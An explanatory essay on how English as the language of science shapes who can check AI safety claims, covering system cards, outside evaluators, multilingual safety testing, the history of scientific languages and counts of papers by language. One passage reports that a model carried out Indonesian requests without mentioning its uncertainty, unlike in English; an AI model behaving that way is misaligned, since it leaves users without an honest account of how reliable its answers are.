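# How the language of science affects who can scrutinize AI research

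## How AI research gets checked, and where language enters

AI researchers publish almost entirely in English, the common language of science. Most of the world's researchers either learned English as a second language or do not read it. Studies of this language barrier usually focus on the burden on authors, including extra hours, editing bills and rejections. The barrier also affects readers, above all those who suspect that a published claim is wrong and want to check it.

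This checking, or scrutiny, matters a great deal for safety claims, which are statements by a developer or researcher that an AI system does not cause a stated harm, or is unlikely to. If a safety claim is false and nobody notices, people who never read it may bear the consequences. Whether non-native English speakers get their own work published is a separate question from whether more people can check what others publish, and one can improve without the other. For example, a laboratory in Brazil could use editing software to double its output of English papers without anyone there ever opening a developer's safety documents.

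### Where the claims appear

Much AI research first appears as a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before peer review, for example on the server arXiv. Readers therefore see a preprint's claims without a record of what other specialists thought of them.

Many of these papers go on to a conference. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, a study of the AI conference ICLR, Lepp and Smith (2025) treat conference papers in computer science as equal to journal articles in other disciplines. Authors submit a manuscript, several researchers from the same field score it and write comments, the authors reply, and a senior reviewer called an area chair weighs the exchange. The review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers are not told each other's names, though either may guess from a preprint already online or from habits of language. Reviewers work from a list of criteria. Lepp and Smith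 collected 56 such lists from leading science and engineering publications and found that 83 of the 504 items, about one in six, concerned clarity. A reviewer may mark a paper down for clarity because its argument is muddled or only because plurals are missing, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

Developers' own safety claims often bypass this process. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, edit, translate and summarize it. A company that releases one usually publishes a system card with it, which reports the company's tests of the model and its judgments of the risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic ran most of the reported tests itself. The developer can also revise a card after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for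 two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, opens with a list of such changes. Sixteen days after publication, Anthropic changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document.

AI companies also publish launch posts and longer risk reports alongside the cards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case as a numbered chain of claims, including one that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Independent researchers post their own results, and their objections to other people's, on blogs and forums.

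### Who does the checking

Before a conference accepts a paper, peer reviewers mostly check the text and seldom rerun the experiments. Researchers who try to replicate the work do rerun them, when they have the code, data and computing power.

Outside evaluators are the nearest thing to reviewers for a developer's claims. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, read a private version of the August risk report along with much other unpublished material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As a condition of this access, Anthropic kept the right to redact. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative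 from the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Government bodies also test models, and Anthropic's June card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute on the models' hacking ability, safeguards and alignment.

Journalists report the results to everyone else quickly, and qualifications get lost. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), published the same day as METR's study, was that the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That line omits "most", "likely" and "well-specified tasks", even though no translation was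 involved. A reader who depends on a newspaper in another language is one step further from the original.

### One doubtful sentence, in five stages

Scrutiny has five stages: finding a claim, reading it, judging it, testing it, and getting an objection heard. A hypothetical computer scientist in Recife speaks Portuguese as her first language and reads English slowly. She has heard that Anthropic's chat website handles harmful requests better than the model alone does, and she doubts that this is true for people who write in Portuguese.

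Finding the claim already takes some English. In the summary of the September card, a PDF on the company's website, Anthropic states that the safety instructions in the system prompt (standing text that the company places ahead of the user's message) "improved its handling of harmful requests". Portuguese search terms work poorly for finding the card, so she needs the field's English phrases, such as "harmless response rate". She also needs the right document in the right version, since Anthropic issued three cards for this line of models between June and November 2026. A Portuguese summary written in the first two weeks after the June card came out would still give the alignment risk as "low".

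Long reports are hard to read in full, even for fluent readers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a forum post on the 319-page June card, acknowledges that its writer skipped parts of the card. A slower reader skips more, and the passage that matters here begins on page 60. Words for degrees of likelihood are also difficult. In the August risk report, Anthropic grades its claims as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", and the argument depends on the differences between these grades. A Portuguese speaker can look up all three in a dictionary, but it won't tell her how far apart Anthropic meant them to be. A translation that uses the same Portuguese phrase for two of them changes the claim.

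Judging means deciding whether the evidence supports the sentence. On page 60 she finds that Anthropic tried harmful requests from 16 policy areas, and that the share of harmless responses was 94.67 percent without a system prompt and 99.53 percent on the website. The company tested in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It did not test in Portuguese, so the sentence can be true of everything Anthropic measured and still not answer her question. To notice this, she needed training in test design more than good English. In other cases, perfect English would not have been enough. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa recounts, the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, which no reader could have learned from the public sentence.

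Her first language helps her at the testing stage, because anyone can use the website and she can write Portuguese requests that sound like those of real users. If Portuguese showed the same gap as the seven tested languages, about 180 requests in each setting, with and without the system prompt, would detect it four times in five at the usual 5 percent significance level. Her doubt is also reasonable. Pandeiro et al. (2026) tried three models in two languages and judged the existing guardrails sufficient, but with room for improvement "particularly for Portuguese". Her Portuguese doesn't help her test Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, because organizations must apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That post came out on November 9, ten weeks after the September card, and from then on any objection to the card concerned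 the previous model, so the extra time needed to read in a second language left less time to object while the model was current.

Finally, a Portuguese-speaking researcher has to get someone to consider her results. She could write to the company, whose system card gives a link to its support page as the point of contact. She could write a paper in English and wait months for reviews, or she could post her results online. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed one of Anthropic's risk decisions two days after the November release, but he wrote in English, in a newsletter that already had readers. A post in Portuguese would reach Portuguese speakers, few of whom can get a system card amended. If she posts in English, readers may judge her grammar as well as her data. One researcher told Lepp and Smith about feeling more willing to contest a review written in "super broken English".

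### The paper, the test and the checker

Discussions of this subject often conflate three meanings of "language": the language of the document, the language in which someone tests the model, and the first language of the person doing the checking. A full Portuguese translation of the September card would help the researcher in Recife read it, but nobody would learn more about how the model behaves in Portuguese. If Anthropic instead added Portuguese to its tests and published the results in English, she would still read as slowly as before.

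Multilingual tests also differ in what they measure. The September card includes a general-knowledge test in 42 languages and a test of harmful requests in seven. On Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, the later model Claude Fable 5.2 scores 99.4 percent as well in Brazilian Portuguese as in English. That score measures ability, not safety, and a model may answer questions equally well in two languages but refuse dangerous requests less reliably in one of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety results in English may not carry over to other languages. It adds that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A model's manner can also vary by language. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, the newsletter writer hilaryan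 (2026) summarizes research by Anthropic in which Claude challenged the user's assumptions in English and Russian but in Indonesian carried out requests without mentioning its own uncertainty.

A checker's first language affects both their ability to test a model and their ability to scrutinize the developer's claims. The Forum wants native speakers with expert knowledge of the hazard to design and grade tests, because translated English questions miss harms that have no English counterpart. But many of these experts would have to read and answer the developer's claims in a language that is not their own.

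### Two expectations about AI tools

LLMs now edit and translate at very little cost, and there are two opposed expectations about what follows.

The hopeful view is that AI tools remove the language barrier. Claudia Taubenheim, a microbiologist and research-integrity consultant whose first language is German, has seen journals reject papers that had robust data, with comments like "improve your English". She points out that many researchers cannot afford professional editing. She drafts in her own words and lets an AI tool correct the grammar and flow. The tools can also help people read and criticize papers written in English. The researcher in Recife could paste page 60 into one, read it in Portuguese, write her objection in Portuguese and post it in English the same afternoon. If thousands of people did the same, informed skeptics would check far more claims.

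The other expectation is that easy fluency will strain reviewers and put newcomers at a disadvantage. Fluent prose used to take effort, so busy reviewers treated it as a sign of less visible qualities. Once everyone can produce it, it no longer helps them tell papers apart. Polished manuscripts multiply while the number of people able to check them does not, which gives editors reason to limit submissions, screen for machine-made text or rely on a known name or university. Newcomers, many of them non-native speakers, would then suffer for an increase they did not cause. Taubenheim shares this worry and notes that AI detectors have flagged the simpler sentences of non-native writers as machine-made. Some of the reviewers whom Lepp and Smith interviewed had begun to treat a ChatGPT-like style as a mark of a non-native author, and to think less of the paper for it. Easy translation could also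 add to reviewers' work if a smooth rendering hides an error that a clumsy one would have exposed.

The two views differ over whether the scarce resource is English or the attention of qualified readers. Making it easier to write in English lets more people take part if English is scarce, but it uses up more of those readers' attention if that is the limit.

### What the evidence can prove

Several kinds of research bear on this dispute, and they support different conclusions. Historical research can show that science once functioned in other languages, but not how large an effect English has now. Counts of papers depend on which journals the index covers. Surveys record only what people remember and are willing to admit. An experiment can isolate the effect of wording by giving reviewers the same abstract in smoother and rougher English, but the task is artificial.

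Studying real reviews avoids the artificial task of an experiment but gives up the experimental control. Lepp and Smith analyzed almost 80,000 ICLR reviews from before and after ChatGPT became available in late 2022, and they state that their analysis is not causal. A natural experiment needs an outside event that changes conditions for some people and not for others, but ChatGPT reached researchers in many countries at about the same time, while the field was growing fast. Conferences also don't record anyone's first language, so Lepp and Smith used the country of the earliest institution listed for each author, which they call "a deeply inexact match". By that measure, a Briton whose earliest listed institution is in Shanghai counts as an author from China.

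Most of these studies are also limited because they measure publication, which is an imperfect proxy for scrutiny. Researchers can publish without checking anyone else's claims, and some checks are never published. If the researcher in Recife gives up on page 60, that won't appear in any count of papers or archive of reviews. A direct measure would have to cover everyone who set out to check a claim, including those who stopped, and few studies attempt that.

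## The historical record: from Latin to English

English has been the overwhelmingly dominant language of science for only about fifty years. Before that, European scientists published in several languages, and earlier still in Latin. Michael Gordin, a historian at Princeton University, traces these changes in *Scientific Babel* (2015) and in interviews about the book. Each change altered who could read and answer a scientific claim. Historians know much more about who published than about who checked their work, so they mostly have to infer who the readers were from the languages those readers had to know.

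### Latin and the vernaculars

From the late Middle Ages, Latin was the lingua franca of Western European scholarship. Gordin gave Inside Higher Ed two reasons for this. The Catholic Church tied education and literacy to Latin, and the few people interested in mathematics and natural philosophy were scattered across the continent, so a writer needed a language they could all read.

Latin helped the scholars who knew it check one another's work. A scholar in Kraków could read a book from Padua without waiting for a translator, and no country's scholars had a head start, since nobody had spoken Latin as a first language for a thousand years. But learning Latin took schooling, and most craftsmen and most women never learned it, so they could not read scholarly work or dispute it.

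Around 1610 Galileo switched from Latin to Italian, and writing science in local languages spread north. Newton published his *Principia* in Latin in 1687 and his *Opticks* in English in 1704. In Humanities' *Impertinent Questions with Michael D. Gordin* (2015), Gordin says it is virtually impossible to find important scientific work in Latin after about 1830. The Reformation had weakened the Church's control over learning, more people took an interest in science and engineering, and authors wanted local patrons and clients to understand them. Literate people without Latin could now read science in their own language, but scholars abroad lost access to it. Many of them could not respond to Galileo's Italian works until these were translated into Latin.

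### Three languages and a mistranslated word

By the middle of the 19th century, most European science was written in English, French or German. Scientific American's *Book Review* (2015) of Gordin's book reports roughly equal numbers of publications in the three languages from 1880 to 1910, with German ahead of English by the end. Gordin estimates that German accounted for at most 40 percent of the literature at its height, so it never dominated as Latin had or as English does now.

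When the main languages of science were English, French and German, scientists read more languages than they wrote. Gordin explains in Symmetry's *How English became the language of physics* that a native speaker of one of the three had to read the other two but could publish in his own, and that two scientists might correspond for years with one writing in English and the other in German. A French chemist could therefore object in French to a German paper and expect the German to understand. Russian, Dutch and Portuguese scientists, however, had to write in one of the three languages or find a translator.

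In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight and observed that their properties recur periodically. He published his paper in Russian, then wrote a one-page abstract for readers in Western Europe and asked a colleague to translate it into German. The colleague passed the job to a graduate student, who translated the Russian word for "periodic" as *stufenweise*, which means gradual or stepwise. The German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had been working on his own classification since 1864, could not read the Russian original. He concluded from the abstract that Mendeleev had come very close but had not understood that the system was periodic, and he said so in print in 1870. Mendeleev was furious, and a long and bitter dispute over priority followed.

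Meyer checked the claim conscientiously. He compared it with his own results and published an objection that was fair to the German text but wrong about Mendeleev. The annotated English version of the abstract in Le Moyne College's *Mendeleev's First Periodic Table* helps explain why the error was hard to catch. The published abstract has at least two other slips. One comment pairs sulfur with thallium where Mendeleev meant tellurium, and another calls boron an analogue of boron. Any chemist would notice those, but *stufenweise* made a sensible sentence. A reader could catch that error only by looking at the table, which came through translation well enough to show the repetition.

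A better translation would have removed one grievance, but it might not have prevented the quarrel over who discovered the periodic system. Chemistry World's *Dmitri Mendeleev’s table was not the first* recounts that others had noticed the pattern earlier in the 1860s, including the British chemists John Newlands and William Odling. Gordin himself has said he has no idea who discovered the system.

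### The boycott of German science

The First World War broke up the three-language arrangement. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. Scientists on both sides worked on poison gas. After the war, Allied scientists founded an International Research Council that excluded colleagues from Germany, Austria and the other Central Powers, and they kept up the boycott until 1926.

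At Harvard, the economist Fabian Waldinger noticed date stamps showing that journals from the interwar years had arrived long after publication. He and two colleagues used the breakdown in scientific contact during and after the First World War as a natural experiment. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger 2018) first documents the extent of that breakdown. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. The delay grew to about 500 days in 1917 and was still about 100 in the early 1920s. For the British journal *Nature*, it rose from 10 days to 27. Conference organizers barred Germans from every large international congress in 1919 and still barred them from about half in 1925. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912, none in 1920 or 1924, and 106 in 1928.

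The economists then looked at whom scientists cited. They took papers published from 1905 to 1930 in 160 leading journals and sorted each paper's references to recent work (from the previous five years) by origin: the author's own country, other countries in the same wartime camp, and countries outside the camp. An American paper that cites two American works, one British and one German has shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The effect they estimate is a difference between two differences:

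effect = (outside share − home share) after 1914 − (outside share − home share) before 1914

Over 35,126 papers this came to about −0.22, which they describe as a decline of about 85 percent from the prewar outside share. That percentage is larger than the fall in the outside share itself. A paper's three shares add up to one, so when an author drops a German reference the home share rises, and the formula counts both changes. Their coefficients imply that the outside share fell by about half, from roughly 26 percent of recent references to roughly 14 percent. Relative to home, citations to foreign countries in the same camp fell much less, by 0.07.

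Research in the two camps also became less similar. A program scored titles as similar when their words tend to occur in the same contexts. By this measure, similarity to papers from the other camp fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to papers from the same camp. The program compared English versions of all the titles, so differences of language between the camps cannot explain the result.

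Iaria and colleagues measured the effects of isolation by comparing scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with those who had relied on the best research from home. American biochemists had depended heavily on German research, while American biologists had mostly drawn on American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from foreign research also produced less Nobel-nominated work. Losing access to the most-cited 1 percent of research did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3 percent. The results held when the researchers controlled for the intensity of the war and when they excluded chemists, whom governments had recruited most heavily for weapons work.

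From 1914, scientists in the warring camps lost access to each other's new journals and meetings, but their reading skills stayed much the same. An American who had learned to read German in 1905 could still read it in 1920. Citations to foreign papers from before the war did not fall, so scientists in both camps could still use the other side's work and were willing to credit it. Scientists in neutral countries such as Switzerland and the Netherlands went on citing foreign research as before. The study therefore measures the harm from severed exchange rather than from a loss of language skills.

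The study's estimate of that loss does not carry over to a present-day researcher who reads no English. She may be worse off than the American biochemists, who at least knew the older German literature, or better off if a colleague or a translation program can tell her what is new. The study also measures output and citations, not objections. It bears on scrutiny mostly at the first stage, because researchers have to learn of a result before they can contest it.

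### How English came to stand alone

The boycott eventually changed which languages scientists learned. New international bodies, including the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, adopted English and French as official languages but not German, which had been the leading language of chemistry. After the United States entered the war in 1917, 23 states criminalized the use of German in public or in teaching young children, according to The World's *How did English become the language of science?*. The Supreme Court struck down the laws in 1923, but by then foreign-language teaching in general had collapsed. In 1915, Americans had studied languages about as much as Europeans. Those who became scientists in the 1920s often read only English, at a time when American science was becoming the strongest in the world. Hitler then exiled or murdered German-Jewish scientists and cut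 German universities off from foreign students. Gordin calls the whole process "the serial collapse of German".

Gordin places the tipping point for English's dominance in the 1970s, well before the web, when scientists in Scandinavia, southern Europe and Latin America who had preferred French or German began to publish in English first. Scientists in East and South Asia had already done so.

Native English speakers gained most from the shift to English, since they could now write for everyone without learning another language. But they also became less able to check work published in other languages. An American chemist trained in 1925 could probably read less of the world's chemistry than his teacher could. French and German speakers could no longer expect to be understood in their own languages.

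### Reading Soviet science

American scientists and officials had to keep up with research published in Russian. In a sample of 3,000 entries from *Physics Abstracts*, published in 1965, 76 percent of the papers were in English and 14 percent in Russian. Few Americans read Russian, so the US government paid for translation on a large scale. The National Science Foundation supported "cover-to-cover" editions, in which translators put every article of a Soviet journal into English. It was funding 30 of these in 1964, and another 19 already paid for themselves. The English issues came out 15 to 26 weeks after the translators received the originals.

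*Language and Machines* (1966) is a report by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the National Academy of Sciences formed in 1964 to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation on machine translation. The committee suspected that translators were translating too much, and it cited a test in which referees for American journals judged translated Soviet articles. The referees found 31 percent of 36 physiology papers fit to publish, 23 percent of 41 biophysics papers and 76 percent of 25 cancer research papers. ALPAC gave no matching rate for American manuscripts, so the figures are weak evidence of how Soviet work compared. Translation did, however, allow American specialists to read and judge all 102 papers.

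The hope of translating by machine went back to January 7, 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a Russian-English system in New York. Léon Dostert, a Georgetown professor who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, organized the project. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) describes a program with 250 words and six rules of grammar. The rules determined when to reorder words, which of several meanings to choose, and what to leave out or insert. The program translated about sixty sentences, and Dostert guessed that a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general, Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported. The demonstration made the front page of the *New York Times*. A rival Soviet effort followed, and the CIA began to fund Georgetown's work.

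Dostert's team had chosen the 1954 sentences carefully. A decade later, after some $20 million in government spending, ALPAC presented examples from 1954 alongside recent output from four systems on an ordinary article about space biology. The older sentences were easier to read. In the recent output, the Air Force's system translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics" and serotonin as "gray-fineness", and it printed "onion/bow" for the reader to choose between.

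ALPAC relied on two studies to find out how much this mattered. In the first, researchers at the American Institutes for Research gave people the same Russian documents in conventional human translation, in raw output from the Air Force system, and in output that a human editor had corrected. Compared with the human translation, readers did worse in every respect:

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
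|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing recovered most of the accuracy, but in the earth sciences it hardly improved comprehension.

John Carroll of Harvard, a member of the committee, ran the second study. He had 36 people, half of whom knew Russian, rate sentences from three human and three machine translations of the same passages. They first scored each sentence from 1 to 9 for intelligibility. Then they saw the original, or a careful English version of it, and scored how much information it added to the translation, so a high score meant an unfaithful translation. Among the raters without Russian, the human translations averaged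 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility and the machine ones 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Intelligibility and faithfulness were almost perfectly correlated, with only a few sentences as exceptions. Garbled English in the 1960s was therefore a useful warning to distrust a passage. Meyer had no such warning when he read Mendeleev's abstract, and readers who rely on today's fluent systems may not have one either.

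ALPAC also worked out when raw machine output would save money:

saving = human cost − machine cost − (readers × hourly pay × extra reading time)

Human translation cost $21.60 per thousand Russian words, and machine translation cost $7.63. But each reader, paid $10 an hour, needed an extra 0.08 hours to read the machine output, which added 80 cents. Machine translation therefore saved $13.17 if one person read it, but cost more than human translation once there were 18 readers. One agency routinely distributed 175 copies, and with that many readers machine translation cost about $126 more. These figures include the cost of slower reading but not of misunderstanding, so they probably understate the cost of machine translation.

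The committee concluded that there was "no emergency in the field of translation" and no foreseeable prospect of useful machine translation. Translators were plentiful and underemployed. It recommended supporting linguistics as a science and making human translation faster and cheaper. It also suggested that heavy users of Soviet research learn to read it in Russian, which a scientist could do in his own field after 200 hours of study or less. By the time Nelson (1967) reported on the committee's findings, only a handful of American institutions still had machine translation projects.

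ALPAC was right about the quality of machine translation output. Its finding that there was no unmet need is weaker, because it inferred this largely from the lack of requests, and people seldom request papers they have never heard of. The committee remarked that English speakers had less need of translation than scientists of any other native language. But it was assessing American needs, so it had no reason to consider how a Brazilian physicist coped with a literature that was three-quarters English.

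Witnesses told the committee that the government's use of translations was "analyst-limited", meaning that if translators produced more, no analysts would be free to read it. Their testimony counts against the idea that translation alone produces more checking. Skeptics of today's AI writing tools make much the same point about reviewers.

### One language to learn

On a favorable reading of this history, a single language lets anyone who learns it check anyone else's work. Before 1914, a Portuguese-speaking physicist who wanted to follow the whole field and contribute to it had to write one foreign language and read two more, whereas now she needs only one. Gordin counts easier collaboration as a benefit and sees no linguistic reason why the common language had to be English.

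On a less favorable reading, the shift to English moved the burden of learning languages onto people who don't speak it natively. English speakers once had to read French and German and now need no foreign language, while German speakers, who once had to read two foreign languages, now have to write in one. Gordin says that a student with no gift for English, however talented, is "almost certainly locked out" of the relevant literature and a scientific career. Work in other languages reaches a narrower community, so outsiders can miss both its errors and its corrections to work in English. A language can also fall behind in vocabulary. Gordin holds that any language can express modern science if its speakers create the terms, but speakers of most languages no longer do, and a critic without those terms has trouble explaining a technical objection to her own colleagues.

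Both readings fit the facts, and historians can't weigh them against each other from the record because language never changed by itself. German declined while Germany lost two wars and drove out many of its best scientists. English rose while the United States had the money, the laboratories and many of the refugees. American science might have become just as dominant if everyone had kept reading three languages. During the boycott, the clearest break in this history, contact between scientists changed but their languages did not. To isolate the effect of language, a historian would need a scientific community that switched languages while its funding, members and foreign contacts stayed the same, and none of the shifts from Latin to English comes close to that.

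## Counting papers by language

Researchers have estimated the share of scientific papers published in English in recent decades by using databases with tens of millions of records. Their estimates range from 68 to 96 percent, mostly because the databases cover different journals and identify a paper's language in different ways.

### What the databases cover

Clarivate's Web of Science and Elsevier's Scopus have been the standard sources for decades. Both are selective about the journals they include. Clarivate considers how often other papers cite a journal, which favors English-language journals because more scientists can read and cite them. Mongeon and Paul-Hus found in *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus* (2015) that both databases overrepresent journals from a few countries, including the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Only 21 percent of Chinese journals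 in natural science and engineering were in both, so a study of Chinese engineering could produce quite different results depending on which database it used.

OpenAlex, which the nonprofit OurResearch launched in 2022, is free and includes almost any scholarly work with a basic online record. *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2024) compares it with Web of Science for articles from 2000 to 2020 and includes a manual check of a sample. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025) is the largest recent count, covering 87.6 million articles and conference papers from 1990 to 2023. It uses Dimensions, a commercial database that is broader than Web of Science, and takes each paper's language from OpenAlex.

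Even these databases miss many small journals. *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing* (Khanna, Ball and colleagues, 2022) examined journals that run on Open Journal Systems, free software with which a university department or learned society can publish a journal itself. It found 25,671 active journals in 136 countries, 45 percent of them in Indonesia. The journals publish in 60 languages overall, and nearly half publish in more than one. Web of Science covers 1.2 percent of these journals and Scopus 5.7 percent.

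| What the researchers counted | Share in English | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in Web of Science, 2000–2020 | 96.4% | Céspedes and colleagues |
| Documents in Scopus | 92.6% | Khanna and colleagues, from an earlier study |
| Articles and conference papers in Dimensions, 2023 | 85.5% | Pradier and colleagues |
| Articles in OpenAlex as labeled, 2000–2020 | 75% | Céspedes and colleagues |
| The same articles, corrected by hand-checking | 68% | Céspedes and colleagues |
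| Journals on Open Journal Systems that publish mainly in English | 49.7% | Khanna and colleagues |

The last row counts journals, so a title with six articles a year weighs as much as one with six hundred.

Some of the journals that the selective databases leave out are surely bad, which may be part of why they are left out. Khanna and colleagues, who have ties to the project that makes the software, checked their journals against two lists of suspected predatory journals, which take authors' money and skimp on review. They found 1.0 percent on one list and 1.4 percent on the other, which rules out wholesale fraud but doesn't show how good the rest are. Money is also a factor. Simard, Basson and colleagues, in *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024), found that the two selective databases have lower coverage of open access journals, including those that charge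 neither authors nor readers. English-only journals are considerably more common among those that charge authors a fee.

### How one literature can be 95 or 75 percent English

Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers in a year, 750 in English and 250 in other languages. A broad index that covers all of them shows English at 75 percent. A selective index covers 570 of the English papers and 30 of the others, so its English share is 570 out of 600, or 95 percent. Both counts are correct. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of English papers for every paper in another language:

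odds in the index = odds in the literature × (coverage of English papers ÷ coverage of other papers)

The literature in this example has three English papers for every paper in another language. The selective index covers 76 percent of the English papers and 12 percent of the others, so it contains 19 English papers for every other paper (3 × 76 ÷ 12 = 19), which makes it 95 percent English.

The same rule gives a rough estimate of how strongly Web of Science favors English. Its 96.4 percent English share means odds of about 27 to 1, compared with about 2.1 to 1 for the corrected OpenAlex figure. If nearly everything in Web of Science is also in OpenAlex, then an English article in OpenAlex is about 13 times as likely as one in another language to also be in Web of Science. The bias also affects measures of individual scientists' output. In *How English-Centric Metrics Distort Global Scientific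 Productivity*, Mukhopadhyay describes a survey in which several groups who seemed less productive had higher totals once the researchers counted papers in every language.

### Mislabeled papers

OpenAlex assigns a language by running a detection program on a paper's abstract, or on its title if there is no abstract. Many non-English journals print an English abstract so that readers abroad can find their papers, and the program then labels the whole paper as English.

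To measure how often OpenAlex mislabels an article's language, Céspedes and colleagues had 14 people look up 6,836 articles and note the language of the full text. They could determine the language of 5,747 articles and estimated that 14.7 percent of OpenAlex's labels were wrong. After correction, the number of Russian articles nearly tripled and the number of Chinese ones nearly doubled. The team estimated that OpenAlex labels about 5.5 million Chinese articles as English. That estimate is uncertain because the sample included at most 1,335 articles labeled English, and only a little over 3 percent of those, or about 40 articles, were in Chinese. The direction of the error is much more certain, because far more Chinese and Russian articles are labeled English than the reverse.

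The review article *OpenAlex* (2025) cites a study by Mongeon and colleagues that found no clear difference in accuracy between OpenAlex's language labels and those of Web of Science. This is compatible with the finding that OpenAlex labels languages less accurately than its rivals, since a database with hardly any Chinese papers has few of them to mislabel.

Coverage can also change without notice. According to OpenAlex, China's output of English-language papers caught up with that of the United States in 2011 and then fell steeply until 2016, but Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth over the same years. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations, one of which was that OpenAlex had assigned foreign institutions to China by mistake. They checked the 50 largest institutions that had papers in 2011 and none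 in 2016, and all 50 were Chinese.

The second explanation held up. Between 2003 and 2011, 60 to 70 percent of the Chinese papers in OpenAlex came from the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest database of scholarly publications. By 2016 the share was 1.6 percent. When Zheng and colleagues read a sample of CNKI papers that OpenAlex had labeled as English, 99 percent were in Chinese. The boom and slump in "English" papers from China therefore came mostly from Chinese-language papers entering and leaving OpenAlex. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI's restrictions on overseas users cut off OpenAlex's supply of these papers, but their evidence is circumstantial. They also found many mislabeled papers from Indonesia but few from France or South Korea.

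### More languages, but few citations to them

In Dimensions, the share of papers in English fell from 93.9 percent in 1990 to 85.5 percent in 2023. The number of English papers grew from about 877,000 a year to nearly 5 million, but papers in other languages grew faster. Calculated from the shares, they increased about fifteenfold, from about 57,000 a year to about 846,000. Most of the change in shares came from Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish. French, the second most common language of science in 1990, had dropped to about 1 percent by 2023.

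These figures seem to contradict older counts, which showed English displacing other languages. In MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, the non-English share fell from 47 percent in 1966 to 10 percent in 2000, according to *Open access for the non-English-speaking world*. Part of the later recovery in the non-English share is real. Indonesia's government ordered universities in 2014 to make their publications freely available, and thousands of journals there adopted Open Journal Systems. Another part comes from better indexing, as Pradier and colleagues acknowledge, because 1990 journals that were never indexed are missing from the 1990 figure. Computing has mostly not shared in the recovery. Almost all papers in natural science and engineering, the broad category that includes computing, are in English.

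Pradier and colleagues also counted the languages of the documents that papers cite, which comes closer to measuring who reads whom. Of 1.48 billion references, 98.9 percent are to documents in English. Even in the countries that publish least in English, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Angola, at least 92 percent of references are to English documents. So researchers in those countries regularly draw on research in English, while researchers in English-speaking countries rarely cite work in other languages.

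To separate preference from supply, the team took the share of references in a language's papers that go to other papers in that language, then divided it by the language's share of all papers. If half the references stay within a language that accounts for a tenth of all papers, the ratio is 5. English papers cite other English papers about as often as supply would predict. In Indonesian papers, more than a quarter of references are to other Indonesian papers. Indonesian made up 2.7 percent of all papers even in 2023, so Indonesian papers cite each other more than nine times as often as supply would predict.

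The figure of 98.9 percent is probably too high. Dimensions has reference lists for only about 55 million of the papers, and English papers are much more likely to have them. Both databases also depend on digital object identifiers, the permanent codes that publishers buy for their articles. More than half of the Latin American journals in one large directory have no permanent identifiers. Research is therefore more multilingual than the counts show, by an unknown amount.

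Even a perfect count of references would show only that authors used a paper, or at least wanted to mention it. Like a count of papers, it would miss any checking that was never published.

### What a search in English misses

Conservation scientists have done the most to find out what a field misses by reading only English. In *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016) searched Google Scholar for "biodiversity" and "conservation" in 16 languages. They found 75,513 documents from 2014, of which 35.6 percent were not in English. Most of these were in Spanish, Portuguese or Chinese. The search also found reports that had not been peer reviewed, so the figure is not a share of journal articles.

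The team then checked how many of these documents a person searching in English could have found. Of 95 documents from the Spanish search, 46 had neither a title nor an abstract in English, and more than half of those 46 were journal articles, books or theses. In a Japanese sample, 35 percent had neither. An English title did not always help. Amano had published six papers in Japanese, all with English titles. When he searched Google Scholar for those titles, he found only two of the papers, though he found all six by their Japanese titles.

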